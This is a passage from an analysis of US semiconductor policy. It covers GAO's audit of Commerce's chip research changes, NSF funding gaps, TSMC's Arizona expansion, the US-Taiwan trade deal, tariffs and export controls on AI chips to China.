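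By November 24, Commerce had announced at least $1.8 billion in final research awards under the new approach, about half of it for quantum computing. Cytera (2026) describes Washington as moving from subsidizing foundries to supporting a broad range of AI computing technology in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*. The July letters fit that description, but so far quantum companies have received more in final awards than AI hardware companies.

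### The missing plan

Commerce revived the National Semiconductor Technology Center on paper in April 2026, with a charter under which the department will run the center itself. The charter lists the Defense and Energy departments and NSF as members, but as of May, Commerce officials had not yet contacted any of the three about it.

GAO compared Commerce's plans for the center with six requirements in the law. The plans matched the law most closely on research topics, since the open call allows projects in all four technical areas that Congress named. The gaps on the other requirements were large. The charter does not mention the national research strategy that the center must follow. Congress required an investment fund created in partnership with the private sector, but Commerce set up its version alone, by amending the open call so that it could invest in companies without tying the money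 to a particular research project. Officials had no details on training beyond the wording of the law.

Commerce also let its Industrial Advisory Committee lapse in November 2025. Congress had required this panel of outside experts to assess the research programs. The panel met five times between December 2022 and August 2024.

An administration can change research priorities, and Congress left Commerce room to choose projects. But GAO objects that Commerce dismantled programs the law requires before it had a detailed plan for replacing them. GAO estimates that at least two years of planning were lost because of the changes to the center, in addition to the $64.1 million, and warns that the delay could prolong US dependence on foreign suppliers. That warning is harder to test, because GAO audited compliance with the law and did not judge whether the new projects are better or worse science.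 Its auditors interviewed four of the nine recipients of research awards of $100 million or more.

However, the new awards do little for the start-ups and universities that CRS asked about in 2023. Natcast's members would have shared its EUV site and prototyping line. An award to xLight may produce a better light source, but it doesn't give universities access to a facility where they can make chips.

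GAO recommended that Commerce produce a detailed plan and timeline for the center, and set out how and when it will re-establish the advisory committee. It also recommended that Commerce either go ahead with the two remaining packaging awards or plan another way to run that program. Commerce agreed to all three recommendations, and said it was talking to the packaging recipients and would create a committee that better met the law's directives. Commerce has until August 2027 under GAO's timetable, and GAO lists all three as open.

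Commerce probably still has enough money to build the center. Even if every preliminary award becomes final, the awards and spending described here would use less than half of the $11 billion. But Commerce has kept signing awards since it agreed to write a plan, and each one leaves less money for what the plan will require.

### The science budgets

Congress funded the chip programs from the start. In the "Science" part of the act, Division B, it authorized large budgets for research agencies but left the actual funding to later appropriations, which have fallen far short of those budgets.

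The gap is widest at NSF, a major funder of university research. CRS's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) reports that the act authorized budgets rising from $11.9 billion in fiscal 2023 to $18.9 billion in fiscal 2027. Actual funding has slipped instead:

| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $15.65 billion | $9.06 billion | $6.59 billion |
| 2025 | $16.71 billion | $9.06 billion | $7.65 billion |
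| 2026 | $17.83 billion | $8.75 billion | $9.08 billion |

The 2025 figure includes $234 million for research facilities that President Trump canceled. The 2026 appropriation figure comes from the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026). CRS gives a larger gap for 2026, $13.9 billion, because it published its report in January, before Congress had settled the budget. The report therefore compared the authorized amount with the president's request of $3.9 billion, less than half of what Congress later gave NSF.

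Other research agencies also received less than the act planned. The Association of American Universities, whose members depend on this funding, calculates in its *CHIPS and Science Funding Update* that research agencies were nearly $3 billion short in fiscal 2023 and about $7.5 billion short in 2024. In *The Untold Story of the CHIPS and Science Act*, the Federation of American Scientists puts the combined gap for NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science at more than $8 billion, most of it at NSF.

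NIST's budget rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion in fiscal 2026. But figures in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) show that $663 million of the new total was for one-time projects chosen by Congress. Without those projects, the budget grew by about 2%.

These shortfalls break no law. CRS notes that Congress also authorized rising NSF budgets in 2002, 2007 and 2010, then appropriated less than those targets. After inflation, NSF's 2025 funding was only $195 million higher than in 2003.

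The gap will probably widen again in fiscal 2027, when the authorized amount reaches $18.9 billion. The president requested $4.0 billion for NSF, and in April 2026 a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026).

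## Does the policy secure the chips that frontier AI needs?

The United States now makes some of the advanced logic chips that AI relies on, but it can't yet make a complete top-end AI processor without parts or services from Asia. TSMC's Phoenix fab has produced these logic chips in volume since late 2024. Most of the memory and packaging for AI processors still comes from Asia, and the main American packaging plants will not open until about 2028.

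### What an AI processor needs

A processor for training or running large AI models contains a leading-edge logic chip, which does the calculations, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data quickly. An advanced packaging plant joins them. A shortage at any stage limits the number of finished processors, so a new fab adds little to output if the packaging plants are full.

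As of January 2025, about 59% of CHIPS award funding was for leading-edge logic chips and 20% for leading-edge memory, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those shares come to roughly $18 billion and $6 billion. TSMC's award matters most for AI because TSMC makes chips for Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI processors. Intel could become an alternative. In September 2025 it agreed to make products that work with Nvidia's AI systems, but not Nvidia's main processors.

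The main producers of HBM are Micron and two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung. CRS groups HBM with other advanced memory, so its 20% figure doesn't show how much of the money helps AI. SK hynix was awarded up to $958 million in grants and loans for a plant in Indiana that will package HBM, and the plant will still need memory chips from abroad. Micron has a much larger award for making memory in the United States, but its New York fab won't open until late 2030.

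Amkor, an American packaging company, has an award of up to $407 million, about 1% of the total, for a plant in Peoria, Arizona. It moved the project to another site in the city and delayed the start of production from 2027 to 2028. Residents had worried that the local water system could not remove the plant's industrial chemicals, but the city attributed the move to market demand and a larger project.

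### What still happens only in Taiwan

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* (2026) reported in November that Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips. The report did not define "advanced", give a year, or say whether the figure measures capacity, output or sales. The figure almost certainly refers to logic chips, since South Korean companies and Micron lead in advanced memory. It is also based on where factories are, not who owns them, so TSMC's output in Arizona should reduce it. It is best treated as a rough indication of how concentrated production is.

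TSMC's Phoenix fab makes 4 nm chips. A second fab there will start making 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). TSMC has given no date for 2 nm production in Arizona. Until each process starts there, customers who want TSMC's 3 nm or 2 nm chips have to get them from Taiwan. Samsung and Intel have advanced processes elsewhere, but moving a chip from one foundry to another usually requires a costly redesign.

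Packaging is even more concentrated. 中央社's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times report, says that TSMC does nearly all of the world's advanced packaging and that this has made the United States more dependent on Taiwan than before. 赵颖's *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美* (2026), an article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that TSMC's packaging plants are in six parts of Taiwan. Its lines for CoWoS, the method it uses to join logic chips and HBM, have been full since 2024 and have orders into 2027. TSMC plans to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would bring it to about 19 times its 2022 level.

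TSMC also plans two packaging plants in Arizona and has applied for a building permit for the first. In June 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor to expand advanced packaging and testing in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). Until these plants open, most AI chips made in Phoenix will probably have to go to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade of Taiwan would disrupt the supply of AI processors even if the Arizona fabs kept running. The packaging research that Commerce canceled or stalled would not have closed this gap soon, because it was for developing new methods, not for volume production.

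### TSMC's plans for Arizona

TSMC has enlarged its Arizona project several times, and the policies around it have changed just as often:

| Date | TSMC's step | Policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Announces a $12 billion project | Congress has not yet authorized chip subsidies |
| December 2022 | Announces a second fab, to open in 2026 | The CHIPS Act is four months old |
| January 2024 | Delays the second fab by at least a year, partly over uncertainty about its award | TSMC has no preliminary agreement with Commerce |
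| March 2025 | Adds $100 billion to a $65 billion plan | President Trump favors tariffs over subsidies |
| December 2025 | Reportedly moves the second fab from 2028 to 2027 | The 35% tax credit rate is about to take effect |
| July 2026 | Adds another $100 billion, for a total of $265 billion | The US-Taiwan trade deal is six months old |
| December 4, 2026 | Breaks ground on the fifth phase | The deadline to qualify for the tax credit is four weeks away |

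The December groundbreaking caused some confusion about the size of TSMC's investment. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the company was investing an additional $100 billion, and Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC then explained that Wei had meant the $100 billion he announced in July, and that the total was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). A White House official repeated the $365 billion figure anyway, as 凤凰网's *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (2026) notes. The November CRS report understates the investment because it mentions the $100 billion that TSMC added in 2025 but leaves out the July 2026 increase.

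Both totals are mostly plans. TSMC intends to have 12 fabs and packaging plants in Arizona, but only one is producing chips so far. In *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, Chen (2026) reported in July that TSMC would start installing equipment in the second fab in late 2026 and in the third in September 2027, and that it was still preparing the site for the fourth.

### The US-Taiwan deal and chip tariffs

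In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan reached a trade deal that rewards chip companies for building in America. The general US tariff on Taiwanese goods was to fall from 32% to 15%. In return, Taiwan is to invest $250 billion in the US chip industry and guarantee another $250 billion in credit for other investment. Companies that add chip capacity in the United States can import a set quantity of chips duty-free or at a reduced rate.

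CRS does not say which investments count toward the $250 billion. TSMC's July increase alone would cover 40% of it. If the $100 billion that TSMC added in March 2025 also counts, at most 60% of the commitment would be new.

The exemption from chip tariffs has limited value for now. Trump imposed a 25% tariff on advanced chips in the same month, but most imports are exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026). A company gains little from an exemption if its customers would not have paid the tariff. The quotas would become much more valuable if the administration applied the tariff to more chips, so they may influence investment mainly by protecting companies against future tariffs.

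In February the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs. Trump had used that law to impose the 32% rate, so the ruling removed the threat that had made a 15% rate attractive. The ruling did not affect the chip tariff, which he imposed under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, a law on imports and national security. The administration can also seek new tariffs through an investigation of excess manufacturing capacity in Taiwan and 15 other markets.

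As of November 19, 2026, Taiwanese officials still wanted to keep the deal, but Taiwan's legislature had not approved it.

### Subsidies, tariffs or demand?

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) describes the $100 billion that TSMC added in July as a result of the January trade agreement. *TSMC sees structural AI growth, expands Arizona capex* (Yang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, instead attributed the expansion to AI chip demand, which the company expects to stay strong for years. Both have an interest in the explanation they give, since the administration wants to show that its tariffs work and a finance chief has to persuade investors that new fabs will pay for themselves.

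The best evidence for demand as an explanation is the second Phoenix fab. TSMC had already committed to building it, and reportedly moved production forward by a year without any change in its CHIPS award. An executive attributed this to "AI-related demand from our customers". But demand better explains why TSMC needs more capacity than why it puts that capacity in Arizona, since it could serve the same customers from Taiwan, where it is also expanding.

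The grant is a weak explanation for the recent growth in TSMC's planned investment, which has risen from $65 billion to $265 billion. The grant has stayed at about $6.6 billion, now about 2.5% of the total. The Section 48D credit is a more likely explanation because it grows with spending. The timing of the fifth phase also fits. TSMC broke ground in December, and although it might have done so anyway, waiting until January could have lost it a credit worth 35% of its qualifying investment.

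Demand probably determined how fast TSMC expanded, and public policy helped determine where. The evidence isn't enough to separate the effect of tariffs from that of the tax credit, because the tariff threats, the higher credit rate and the trade deal all arrived within a year. If the credit matters most, letting it lapse would put the later phases at risk, but if tariffs do, the Supreme Court's ruling may have already weakened the incentive.

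Michel objects that the credit subsidizes data centers. If companies can claim it for data centers, taxpayers will add to the demand for AI processors without adding to the American capacity to make them.

### The chips that AI leaves behind

Only about 10% of CHIPS award funding, or $3.1 billion, was for current-generation and mature-node chips. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) cites observers who see tensions in East Asia as a risk to the supply of mature-node chips as well as leading-edge ones. Mature-node chips made up 88% of the chips sold worldwide in 2023 but 40% of sales by value, according to the CRS report *Section 301 and China* (2026). They control power in electric vehicles, run displays and sensors, and meet most military needs. AI data centers also need them, for example in power supplies.

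The AI boom makes the problem worse. TSMC reportedly plans to make fewer mature-node chips as demand for leading-edge ones grows, and other large manufacturers have signaled similar cuts. Chinese companies are well placed to win their customers. China made 34% of the world's mature-node chips in 2024, according to the research firm TrendForce, and CRS says its share could pass 38% by 2030. In the narrower market for 28–65 nm chips, China's share rose from 18% in 2020 to 31.5% in 2023.

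These shares of world production don't measure how much American companies rely on Chinese chips. CRS gives no figure for that, and imports would be hard to count because many chips arrive inside finished products.

In December 2025 the US Trade Representative found that China was using unfair practices to dominate the semiconductor industry, and set a tariff on Chinese chips at 0% until June 2027 while the two countries negotiate. Congress could press for an immediate increase. It could also extend tariffs to imported products that contain Chinese chips, such as appliances, which a tariff on chips alone would not cover.

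CRS also suggests that mature-node fabs can prepare a region for advanced ones. In Kumamoto, Japan, TSMC is building a leading-edge fab next to a mature-node fab it completed in 2024, and can draw on the same local suppliers and training programs. But TSMC went straight to 4 nm in Phoenix, so a region doesn't need a mature-node fab first. The needs of the industries that use mature chips are a stronger reason to subsidize them.

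### Export controls

The United States is trying to increase its own chip production with subsidies and slow China's with export controls. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, has tightened the rules since 2018. In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of advanced processors and the machines that make them. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and equipment for advanced packaging, so the controls now cover all the main parts of an AI processor. They also apply to foreign companies that use American technology, including TSMC.

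The rules have gaps. In 2024 Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US restrictions, obtained AI chips made by TSMC through another company. Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make HBM, was not on the main US blacklist as of September 2025 and could still buy American chipmaking equipment.

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that fall just below the limits. After BIS restricted its A100 and H100 processors in 2022, the company offered China the A800 and H800, which exchange data with other processors at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its AI model. BIS restricted both chips in 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20. In 2025 the Trump administration required a license for the H20, then approved sales in August on the condition that the government receive 15% of the proceeds.

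Supporters of looser controls argue that sales help American companies compete and keep Chinese customers dependent on them, while restrictions push China to develop its own chips. Supporters of tighter controls reply that sales give China chips it can't yet make. They disagree largely about whether China would slow its own chip development if it could buy American chips. The evidence suggests it would not. China adopted its plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, four years before the United States began tightening controls. After the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, Chinese regulators raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip.

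Tighter controls still have a cost. China has retaliated by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers need.

The 15% payment raises a separate legal problem, because the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports and a federal law bars BIS from charging fees for export licenses. CRS suggests that Congress examine whether the government has the authority to take the money. Some former officials also object to trading national security decisions for revenue.

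Exports can reduce the American supply of AI processors because Chinese and American customers compete for the same limited production. A Senate amendment proposed in 2025 would require companies exporting advanced chips to certify that American buyers had the first chance to buy them and that the sale would not delay American orders. Of the measures CRS describes, this one would do the most to protect domestic buyers during a shortage, though it would not add production capacity.

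The CRS account of Nvidia's sales ends in September 2025, so it does not cover later licensing decisions. That fall, the United States and China agreed to pause some of their tariffs and export controls for a year. Some members of Congress instead want tighter export controls. H.R. 8170 and S. 4281, which CRS described in August 2026, would give allied countries 150 days to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China.
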